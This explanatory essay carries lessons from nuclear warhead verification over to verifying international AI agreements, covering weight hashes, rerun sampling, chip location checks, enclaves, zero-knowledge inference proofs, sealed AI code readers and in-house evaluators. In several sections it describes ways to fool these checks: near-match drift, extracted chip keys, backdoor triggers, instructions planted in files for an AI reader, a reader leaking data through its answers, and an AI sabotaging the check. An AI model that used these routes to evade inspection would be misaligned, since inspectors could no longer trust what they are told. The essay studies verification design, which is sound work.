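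It is also difficult to show that the system can reject a fake. If an inspector tested the preloaded detectors with nothing in the beam, the left one would show 1,600 bubbles, and subtracting the known 1,000 would give its secret preload. The two sides can safely demonstrate a rejection with detectors preloaded for a non-secret object, but this doesn't test the preloads the host made for the warhead.

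### What still needs checking

The inspector gets much better access to the equipment. Before the inspection, the inspector picks some bubble detectors to use from the host's collection and takes others home. Afterwards, the inspector can have any of the used ones squeezed and irradiated again to check that they respond properly. A host that supplied dead detectors with 1,000 permanent bubbles in each would risk being caught. With an information barrier, the inspector could not do this test after a secret measurement.

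Even so, Philippe and colleagues allow the inspector only to count the bubbles in the used detectors by an agreed method. They specifically rule out measuring how radioactive the neutrons have made the detectors. That radioactivity fades with time, so it could help an inspector separate the preload from the later measurement. Before the host lets a detector leave the building, it has to be sure that the inspector will not measure this radioactivity and that preloaded bubbles look the same as new ones.

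Both sides also monitor the neutron source with their own counters. If the host could secretly block the beam, it could preload every detector with 1,000 bubbles, and an empty box would pass the test. The generator contains electronics, but it never holds secret data, so the inspector can study it as closely as necessary.

The foil methods work only if nobody changes the foil, filter or plates between the two measurements. A host that secretly added a millimetre of uranium to the plates could remove a millimetre from the warhead without changing the spectrum. Vavrek and colleagues suggest joint custody of the foil. This should be much easier than guarding a machine for months, because both measurements can take place on the same day.

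Their detectors are ordinary electronic ones, and a rigged detector could replay the spectrum of the reference warhead. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector could supply the instruments in several identical copies. The host would take apart all but two, which would then do the measuring. They calculate that if two of *n* copies were rigged, the chance that both would escape examination is 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)), or about 2 per cent for ten copies. The host's risk of being spied on could be higher, because one rigged copy might be enough to leak a secret, and one rigged copy out of ten would escape examination 20 per cent of the time.

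Other governments would have to take the result on trust, because a flat count of 1,000 looks the same whether it comes from a real inspection or from two governments that made it up together. It convinces only the inspector, who made the random choice. Cryptographers usually want a zero-knowledge proof to convince only the verifier, but Marleau and colleagues point out that in arms control the two sides may want to convince third parties as well.

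### The first genuine warhead

All these methods compare one item with another. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). But if the reference is a fake, every copy of it will pass. Marleau and colleagues note that all the items a host declares could be identical to one another and no different from an empty container. They saw no way around the need for a reference that the inspector already trusts.

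The initialisation problem is how to establish that the first item to enter the system is what the host says it is. The US Department of Energy had already encountered it in the 1990s in its study of dismantlement. The Princeton protocol adds a practical burden, because the reference warhead must be present at every inspection.

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a missile on active duty. Inspectors would arrive at a base unannounced, choose a missile at random, and follow its warhead to the inspection site under joint guard. The argument is that a state relies on its deployed missiles to deter attack, so it is unlikely to put fakes on them. It might still put fakes on a few if it knew inspectors were coming.

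Marleau and colleagues suggest choosing several deployed warheads and using the zero-knowledge comparison to check that they are identical. Suppose a fifth of the missiles in a large field carry fake warheads and the inspector chooses three missiles at random. The chance that all three carry fakes is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The chance of a mixture, which the comparison should expose, is 48 per cent. In the remaining 51 per cent of cases, all three warheads are genuine and the inspector has a good reference. To have a 90 per cent chance that all three were fake, the host would have to put fakes on about 97 per cent of its missiles, which would largely disarm its own missile force.

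This is the best available answer for warheads on missiles, but it does not cover the whole stockpile. Each type of warhead needs its own reference, and a treaty on dismantlement may well include retired types that are no longer on any missile. Bombs and short-range weapons may never leave storage. The inspector must also track the reference warhead from the base, using seals that a state might be able to defeat. Vavrek and colleagues leave the question open because a full answer would require secret information about how a country moves and guards its weapons.

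### Records of warheads

A warhead's history could be evidence that it is genuine, if the host could not rewrite that history later. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "warhead passport". Each time a country moves or services a warhead, it sends the other side a commitment, which is a hash of the new entry combined with secret random numbers. The commitment hides the entry, but the country cannot later change the entry unnoticed. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so the entries form a chain.

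Each commitment comes with a short zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows the treaty's rules. For example, the proof can show that a warhead went to a permitted site within the permitted time, without naming the site. Preparing a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented computer, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. From time to time, each side can ask the other to reveal parts of selected entries, such as a location. Perry and Zhukov combine an American hash function with a Russian one so that neither country has to rely on the other's.

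These proofs are about the database, and a person has to enter what each container holds. A host could put scrap metal in a container, give it a passport and move it according to the rules, and every proof would be valid. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have good reasons to keep their own inventories accurate, since an error could mean losing track of a weapon. But a country could keep an accurate inventory for itself and prepare a false one for its treaty partner. Perry and Zhukov point out that satellites might expose inconsistencies, and that the system has to work alongside on-site inspections.

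Passports could still help with the choice of a reference warhead. If a country had committed to a record of a weapon's history years before an inspector chose that weapon, it could not invent a convincing history afterwards. It would have had to plan the deception from the first entry, without knowing which weapon the inspector would choose.

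## How far the problem carries over to AI models with hidden weights

Under an agreement to limit AI, inspectors would face a problem much like the one at the warhead store. A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so its owner has strong reasons to hide them, but an inspector can learn little about the model without some kind of access to it.

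### What inspectors might have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of rules governments might agree on. A developer might have to keep the number of arithmetic operations in a training run below a limit, or show that a model scores below a set level on a test of dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds the location of the chips, which an inspector has to know before checking what they are doing.

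The size of a training run can be the easiest of these to check. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 100 days they can do at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer cannot have broken a limit of 10²⁶ there, whatever the chips were doing. This is similar to counting missiles, and the inspector learns nothing about the model. But the method covers only chips the inspector knows about, and if a data centre is large enough to break the limit, the inspector has to find out what the chips were used for.

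Checking which model a company has deployed, or whether the model passed a test, requires some access to it. A rival who copied the weights would get the result of the whole training run without paying for it. An enemy could also study a military model for inputs that make it fail. The training data may include private or classified records, and the code contains methods competitors would want. AI has no equivalent of the NPT's Article I, but governments would have a similar reason for caution, because an inspector who could copy a dangerous model might spread the danger the agreement was meant to contain.

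The roles match fairly well:

| | Warhead inspection | AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The state that owns the warhead and the site | The company or state that owns the model and the data centre |
| Inspector | Another state or an international agency | The same |
| Secret item | The warhead or its pit | Weights, training data and code |
| Device | A detector behind an information barrier | Hardware and software that examine the model or the chips' activity |
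| Agreed result | A light for each attribute | Whether the training run was below the limit, or the deployed model is the one that passed the test |
| Certification | The device cannot reveal the design | The device cannot give away weights, data or methods |
| Authentication | The device measured the item and reported the truth | The device examined the right model and reported the truth |
| Initialisation problem | Is the first warhead genuine? | Is the model shown the model in use? |

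The conflict between secrecy and soundness also carries over to AI. A host that runs the data centre can alter the device, and an inspector who sees only the word "passed" cannot tell whether the test was really run or somebody just typed the word.

### What the nuclear record supports

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, Soviet-American and Russian-American limits on missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system for each of these three kinds of agreement has had no known major failure, but weaker, earlier systems did fail. For example, the IAEA's original safeguards concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of them.

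Baker draws "qualified optimism" from this record. Verifying rules on very large training runs could become no harder than the tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system that they could strengthen when the political will arose. Baker also estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less.

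Most of the difficulty is in finding an inspection method that protects secrets. Baker's review does not include warhead dismantlement, where the search for such a method is unfinished. Its precedents for letting inspectors near secrets include the New START inspections, where hiding the warheads under a soft cover was enough because inspectors only had to count them. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that states would let inspectors count chips, but much weaker evidence that they could agree on a way to examine a model with hidden weights.

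Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control "offers no obvious analogues to software or hardware-centered verification". This is true of the treaties but slightly too strong if it includes the research, because the engineers who built information barriers had to work out how one government could check another's chips and programs. Those chips and programs were part of the measuring device, though, and the engineers never had to inspect a program that was itself the secret.

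Other writers doubt the comparison more generally. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collects the main objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one. Software is harder to detect than plutonium, private companies do most of the development, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Governments also disagree about the danger, and no event has persuaded them of it as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz still finds the analogy useful, partly because it can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI before anyone copies them.

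Most of these objections concern whether governments will reach an agreement or can find a secret project. They matter less for an inspector who already has permission to examine a declared model. For that inspector, the main differences from warhead inspection are the size of the secret, the ease of copying it, and the lack of any signal that the host doesn't control.

### Eight trillion bits

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, contains 8 × 10¹² bits. A dishonest device leaking 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to leak them all. The most sensitive figures about a warhead take far fewer bits. A plutonium mass between zero and 8 kilograms, to the nearest gram, takes 13 bits. An isotopic ratio and a radius, each to three digits, take about ten bits apiece. At 1,000 bits a second, the device would leak all three in about a thirtieth of a second.

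A complete weapon design, with drawings, is much larger than those three numbers, but even 10 megabytes of documents would take less than a day to leak at the same speed. A few facts from those documents could be useful on their own, whereas a thief with a tenth of a model's weights cannot run the model.

The host of an AI inspection can therefore tolerate a small leak of weights, although a similarly small leak about a warhead's design would be disastrous. The host mainly worries about routes that can carry data in bulk. A cable that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy out a trillion weights in under 15 minutes, and an inspector's assistant could carry them out on a portable drive. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connection between a group of chips and the outside world so that it can carry the text a model produces, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange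 in training. They propose this to stop distant data centres from secretly training a model together, but it would also slow the theft of weights.

A thief might not need the full 250 years. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the time, with some loss of quality. A rival could also train an imitation on the model's answers without obtaining the weights.

### The secrets that fit in a sentence

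Training methods are much smaller secrets than weights, so a narrow output protects them much less. A new technique might fit in a few lines of code, about 4,000 bits, which would leak in four seconds at the same speed. Sometimes even a single bit is valuable. A developer may have used a great deal of computing to learn that a promising idea fails in a large model, and a competitor who learned only that it fails could skip the experiment.

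Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A competitor who stole a method like these could probably test it on modest equipment. Scher also cites evidence that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scale, so a competitor with few chips might not be able to tell which methods were worth having.

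Even an agreed result can reveal sensitive information. Scher discusses using AI to review a company's code and report only what bears on compliance, for example that the code "implements a novel training algorithm". That report would protect the algorithm's details but reveal that the algorithm exists. Scher adds that inspectors would need to know that the right review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the AI. Authenticating warhead inspection equipment raises the same problems, but an AI reviewer is a far more complicated device.

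A company might therefore accept a device that protected its weights but refuse one that read its code. As with plutonium thresholds, the two sides would have to consider what each permitted answer revealed and how much an inspector could learn by asking repeatedly.

### Copying, hashing and running again

A warhead inspector compares one physical object with another and has to allow for random variation in counts, detector drift and differences in manufacture. With model weights, a hash can show whether two copies of a file are identical. The host could give the inspector a hash of the weights when a model passed its test, and anyone with access to the weights could later recalculate it to confirm that none had changed. The inspector would only have to keep this short hash, whereas the reference warhead has to be present at every inspection.

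The hash does not reveal the weights, because nobody could try every possible set of a trillion numbers. A hash alone would be a poor way to hide a small secret, because a computer could hash all 8,000 possible plutonium masses in less than a second and see which one matched. Perry and Zhukov's warhead passport therefore adds secret random numbers to each entry, and a developer who used a hash to commit to a training method or a single setting would have to do the same.

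An inspector can also have a computation repeated. A developer could save the weights at regular points during training and record the data used in each stage between them. Someone could then rerun randomly chosen stages and check whether each one ends with the saved weights. If 1 per cent of the stages were false, 300 random checks would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. In a run with 100,000 stages, those checks would repeat 0.3 per cent of the work.

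The repeated run may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. AI chips do many additions at once, and the order can vary from one run to the next. The two sides could require a fixed order, which might slow the chips, or accept results that nearly agree. If they accept near matches, a cheating host could try to hide small changes within the permitted difference, much as a host could keep back a little plutonium from each warhead if the measurement allowed for some variation.

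Someone also has to repeat the computation without leaking the weights. A data centre that both sides trust could do this, but Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". An accurate record of one computation also does not account for other work on the same chips. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records cover 95 per cent of that time, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are enough to run 500 chips in secret all month.

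Copying helps the host too. An inspector who watches workers take a warhead apart can keep track of its plutonium, which cannot be copied. A developer can delete a model in front of an inspector and keep another copy elsewhere, which no examination of the data centre would reveal. An agreement to destroy a model would therefore be much harder to verify than an agreement to dismantle a warhead. If someone publishes the weights, controls on the original copy achieve very little. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

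### A signal that the host controls

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, because the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz think AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens.

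A serious objection to copying the warhead methods is that the chip that runs a secret AI model may also be the device that reports on it. In a warhead inspection, the secret item and the measuring device are separate objects. Plutonium emits gamma rays at energies that its owner cannot change, and an inspector with a trustworthy detector can measure them directly. A model is a file and produces an answer only when a computer runs it. If the host owns that computer, the host can run a different model on it or return answers prepared in advance.

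AI chips give off some physical signals, since they use power and exchange data over cables. Baker and colleagues propose power meters and network taps, among other methods. It is easier to tell from these signals that chips are busy than to tell what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that identifying a computation from power use alone would be difficult when a state is trying to disguise it. A host could, for instance, add useless calculations to make a forbidden job look like a permitted one.

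The inspector would therefore want to check the chips, but they are too complex to examine part by part. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. At one transistor a second, a laboratory would need about 2,500 years to check a single H100, and a large training run uses thousands of them. Choosing chips at random would not help if someone had altered the design at the factory. Baker and colleagues describe untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for methods that depend on features inside the chip, and list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as unfinished research. One alternative, closer to the original information barrier, is a simpler device outside the chip that both sides have examined.

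### Is this the model in use?

The warhead inspector has to know that the reference is a real weapon. Scher and Thiergart describe the corresponding difficulty for AI as making sure that the inspector tests the correct model, with the same weights and code as in training or deployment. A company could submit a harmless model for testing and run a different one for its customers. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not which file the chips in a distant data centre have loaded.

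If the AI model is offered as a public service, the inspector can run a blind test, which is very difficult with plutonium. The inspector would send questions through an ordinary customer's account, so the company would not know which questions were the inspector's. Afterwards, a trusted computer could run the committed weights on the same questions to check whether the answers match. If the company used another model for one answer in 50, a test of 150 questions would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

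The company would also have to record everything else that affects an answer, including its hidden instructions to the model, any filters, and the random numbers that help choose each word. A company can change its model in an afternoon, whereas a warhead type may stay in service for decades, and each change to the model would need a new hash and perhaps a new test.

This test resembles the proposal to take a reference warhead from a missile on active duty, since a company has a commercial reason to give customers a model that works well. It has a similar gap, because a model that a company or an army uses only internally has no outside customers. The inspector would have to look for such a model in the unexplained chip-hours.

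The right model can also contain a hidden switch. Someone could train it to behave well unless a particular phrase appeared, and its hash would be the same before and after the phrase triggered the switch. Fujimoto and Benz say that attempts to explain in understandable terms how neural networks work have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. A developer might not know about such a switch, so an honest host could fail to declare it.

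### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025, the United States and China disagreed publicly over whether a chip could contain a device for monitoring its owner. The American company Nvidia had designed the chip, the H20, for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. American lawmakers wanted to know whether smugglers were taking more powerful chips to China. Before a bill on the issue was introduced, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist, said much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

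On 15 May, eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers to build location verification into chips before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

One way to check a chip's location is for a server to send it a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies over fibre within a hundredth of a second must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. That would be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to Beijing. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could imitate it from somewhere else.

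An American official would take such a reply as evidence that the buyer is obeying the rules, but the buyer would see the chip that processes its secrets answering messages from a foreign government. A location reply need not contain any of the owner's data, but the buyer would still have to make sure that the signature carried no hidden message and that the same circuit accepted no other commands. Simmons had found that a missile sensor's signature could carry a hidden message.

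China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July, after the United States lifted its block on H20 sales. According to TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also cited the lawmakers' call for tracking. Nvidia had to provide an explanation and supporting material, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would give anyone remote access or control, Fortune (2025) reported.

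Nvidia gave a longer answer in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia contrasts such features with optional software that the user controls.

The denial did not settle the matter. People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, had demanded "convincing security proofs", and another state-linked outlet then claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, as The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported. The Chinese regulator had cited American experts, not its own examination of an H20. Nvidia had offered assurances but no means of checking them. A convincing proof would have to show that tens of billions of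 transistors and their software contained no hidden function. The same problem led the barrier designers to look for simpler parts.

Both governments may also have had commercial and political motives, and the dispute was about export controls that China had never accepted. Two parties to a treaty could agree on the location check, inspect its design together and impose it on each other's chips. The American bill offered China none of this, but according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. That due process would be American, so it might not reassure a Chinese buyer.

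Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the risk that foreign governments will avoid tracked chips altogether, leaving few chips to track. Nvidia has nevertheless moved towards tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster said company representatives had privately told him they could meet the bill's requirements. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia had previously distinguished optional software from a backdoor, but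 its own software is no longer optional for these companies.

Choosing the right operator for the servers could reduce the distrust. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a trusted third party to avoid conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau would certify that third party. This arrangement might satisfy the chip industry but would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

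## Ways to build a checker for AI that both sides trust

An AI treaty between the United States and China would need a checker that both governments could accept. Most proposals follow one of five designs. In each, a person or machine reads the host's secret information and gives the inspector only a result that the host has agreed to release.

| Design | What reads the secret | Whom or what the inspector has to trust | Closest nuclear remedy | State of development |
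|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected enclave in a chip | A program that both sides approved | The chip's maker | The "trusted processor" of Sandia and VNIITF | On sale, but probably too weak against a state |
| Cryptographic proof | The host's own computers | Mathematics and the inspector's own checking program | Princeton's preloaded bubble detectors | Working prototype for a model's replies |
| Repeating a sample of the work | A jointly guarded computing facility | The facility's chips and guards | Joint design with random selection | Methods of comparison exist, the facility does not |
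| AI reader that the two sides erase | An AI model | Whoever trained the model | China's neural network for spotting decoy warheads | Proposed |
| People under confidentiality rules | Named evaluators | The host, to show them everything, and the evaluators | Anglo-American exercises with real secrets | In use at two companies |

### A protected compartment in the chip

An enclave is part of a chip that runs a program in encrypted memory, where even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change it. Nvidia calls its version for AI chips Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing secret models in an enclave, since it could run only code that both sides had approved. It would also protect the inspector's secrets, such as test questions that the host could otherwise prepare for.

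The inspector finds out what the enclave is running through remote attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its own software. It works roughly as follows:

1. The maker gives each chip a secret key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The host and the inspector read the checking program, approve it and record its hash.
3. The chip loads the program and calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
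4. The inspector sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.
6. The program tests the model and signs the result.

Like the baggage tags at Sarov, the random number shows that the reply is not an old recording. The inspector never sees the weights, and the host can limit the output to a single word.

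Sandia and VNIITF intended their trusted processor to be open to inspection by both sides. With remote attestation, however, the inspector has to trust that the chipmaker built the enclave properly and kept no copies of the keys. An American inspector might trust Nvidia on this, but a Chinese inspector probably would not after the H20 dispute.

The host also has the chips in its own building. Enclaves usually protect a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the computers, and that company has little reason to attack its own chips with laboratory equipment. A host that wanted to break a treaty would have a strong reason to attack them, and years in which to try. Researchers published physical attacks in 2025 that undermined this kind of attestation. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's promised protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical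 attacks.

A host that extracts one chip's key can use it to sign any statement, including a false claim that the approved program has just examined a model and passed it. It would help if the inspector chose at random which chip runs the test. If the host has 10,000 chips and has extracted the keys of 50, the inspector has a 0.5 per cent chance of picking a compromised one. But this works only if each key takes effort to extract, so it gives no protection against a flaw shared by every chip or a maker that kept the keys.

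Another option is to put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Designers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the host declared, and control which other chips it exchanges data with. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues caution that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

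A processor designed by both governments would remove the need to trust Nvidia for the check itself. But a host would be wary of a device that could disable its data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a mechanism for enforcement.

### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A cryptographic proof would let the inspector ignore the host's hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which the company built with academic and industry partners. A provider commits to a model, then proves that a particular reply came from it. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging further messages with the prover.

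The host's own computers do all the computation on the weights. The inspector receives only the commitment and the proofs, and can check them at home with its own program. As with the marbles and buckets, the inspector learns nothing about the secret from an honest result, but here the two sides have no detector to guard between preparation and measurement.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token (a word or part of a word). Committing to the model took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A single H100 then proved about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24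 threads.

Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. At the lower figure, a company that served its customers with 10,000 chips would need another 720,000 to prove every reply. Proving one reply in 1,000 would take 720 extra chips. In about 47 minutes, one H100 could produce 300 proofs of the size Pogorelec describes, and an inspector could check them in an hour and a half.

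This is a large improvement. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model, and therefore infeasible for large models. The two figures come from different systems, so their ratio measures progress only roughly, but spot checks have clearly become practical. Another developer, Attestable, reports 53 tokens a second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. In August, noze found that outsiders could not repeat that test. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, so a suspicious government can run its own tests.

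The code still needs checking. The team used Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. A slower second checking program, written in Lean, agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

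The program that produces the proofs matters most to the host, but it has not been formally verified. A proof of 18.78 megabytes contains about 150 million bits. If a saboteur altered the program to hide data in these bits, a stolen training method of 4,000 bits would easily fit in a single proof. A model with a trillion weights would need more than 50,000 proofs, even if every bit were stolen data. The host can reduce this risk by writing its own program from the published specification. Llama's weights are public, so the trial, like the tests with reference plutonium at Sarov, put no secret at risk.

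A valid proof shows only that the committed model produced a reply. It is not evidence that the model is safe or that its training stayed below a limit, and it gives the inspector no information about chips that the host has not reported. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a scheme in which declared chips may only run permitted models, not train new ones. Proofs or repeated computations could check that work, but the inspector would need separate measures to find undeclared computing.

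### Repeating a sample of the work

A jointly built facility could check training as well as replies. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that both sides can physically secure. The inspector would pick stages of training at random, and the host would send the facility its encrypted records of them. The facility would decrypt the records, repeat each stage, and report only whether the result matched. Nobody would see the weights, but both sides would have to trust the facility's chips and each other's guards.

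The facility could be small, because repeating 0.3 per cent of the work of 10,000 chips would take about 30 similar chips. Two governments could guard these far more easily than a whole data centre. Memory might be a tighter limit than speed. A trillion weights at 8 bits each fill 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and training needs several times as much memory as storing the weights. FlashProve avoids a similar shortage by passing the weights through a single chip one section at a time, and the facility could do the same if its checks didn't need to be fast.

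Small numerical differences complicate the comparison. Suppose a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 40.001 and 39.999 per cent and always picks the more likely one. A rounding difference in the repeated run can reverse their order, and once the model picks the other word, the rest of the answer may be completely different. The facility should therefore feed in the words from the original answer and compare the model's internal numbers at each step.

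An ordinary hash doesn't work for that comparison, because the slightest difference in the numbers changes the hash completely. *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, uses a locality-sensitive hash, which stays similar when the numbers are similar. In its developers' tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the two runs used different types of chip. However, a host trying to cheat could look for changes small enough to pass.

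Adding numbers in a fixed order would make repeated runs match exactly, and it need not slow the chips much. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already do it in training, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5 per cent. But an exact match would probably require the facility to use the same type of chip as the host, and so to rely on the same untrusted supplier. If the two sides prefer older or simpler chips that they can inspect, they will probably have to accept near matches.

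Accepting near matches gives a host more room to cheat the longer the training run is. Suppose each stage of training can differ from its repetition by a small amount *d* in any direction, and later training neither magnifies nor corrects these differences. Over *n* stages, accidental errors point in random directions and add up to about *d*√*n*, while a host that always pushes in the same direction can move the weights by *dn*. With 100,000 stages, the deliberate change is about 316 times as large as the accidental one.

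The facility could detect this by averaging the differences across its checks. Over 300 stages, random errors would average about 0.06*d*, but a constant push would still average *d*. The facility could do the calculation internally and release only a pass or a fail. This test would be harder to apply if the host varied the direction of its pushes according to a secret plan.

Repeating the recorded work faithfully also shows only that the work took place, and the record may contain something forbidden. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool such checks is an unsolved problem, and that the trusted clusters still have to be built.

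### An AI reader that leaves no memory

Some questions are too complicated to answer by checking a threshold or comparing hashes. If an agreement banned a class of training methods, an inspector might want to know whether half a million lines of code contained one of them. An AI model could read the code on a sealed computer and answer yes or no. The two sides would then erase the model and everything it had read. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI could check complex properties without revealing anything beyond the answer, but only if the technology develops favourably.

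A human reviewer would remember at least some of the code. An AI reader's working copy can stay in the room, and the host can destroy the computer's memory afterwards. This also destroys the evidence of how the reader reached its answer, so the inspector has only the answer, as with the green light in a warhead inspection. But the check is easier to repeat than a warhead measurement. If the host has committed to a hash of its code, the two sides can hold another sealed session with a different reader.

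Like China's network for spotting decoys, the reader could contain a backdoor, perhaps triggered by a particular comment in the code. No inspector can find a backdoor by looking through billions of weights, so publishing the weights would help the inspector much less than publishing the short program of an information barrier.

Even if the reader has no switch, the host might be able to cheat by putting misleading instructions in the files the reader examines, since the host writes those files. A gamma detector doesn't have this weakness, because plutonium can't contain instructions for it. Scher also lists the danger that the AI itself might sabotage the check.

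This revives the dispute over who may examine the device in private. If the host gets a copy of the reader in advance, it can test ways to disguise forbidden files. Suppose one in 100,000 rewordings of a forbidden file fools the reader. A host that tried a million rewordings would find about ten that worked. If the inspector keeps the reader secret, the host has to let an unknown model read its code.

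The host could accept a reader program from the inspector if the host controlled everything leaving the room. As in Sandia's divided barrier, the host would supply the hardware and the inspector would supply the program. The host would then certify the sealed computer and its output instead of the reader. It would still need to limit the number of questions, since a dishonest reader could select the most valuable information and encode it in its answers. Twenty yes/no answers can carry 20 bits, enough to reveal a secret training setting to six digits. The inspector would not get true answers to the questions used this way.

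Using several readers from different developers would make cheating harder and errors less likely. If three readers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. But models trained on much the same text may share weaknesses, so all three would probably miss violations more often than that.

Companies already review code with AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot, but the sealed reader for treaty inspections is still a proposal. Scher points out that code review tools traditionally look for bugs and security weaknesses. Their users want them to find problems, whereas a cheating host would want the reader to miss them.

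### People inside the company

Human inspectors can ask follow-up questions and notice things that nobody thought to put in a specification. Scher cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore examine the information and publish only their conclusions, much as an information barrier does.

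Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers and cannot veto their reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

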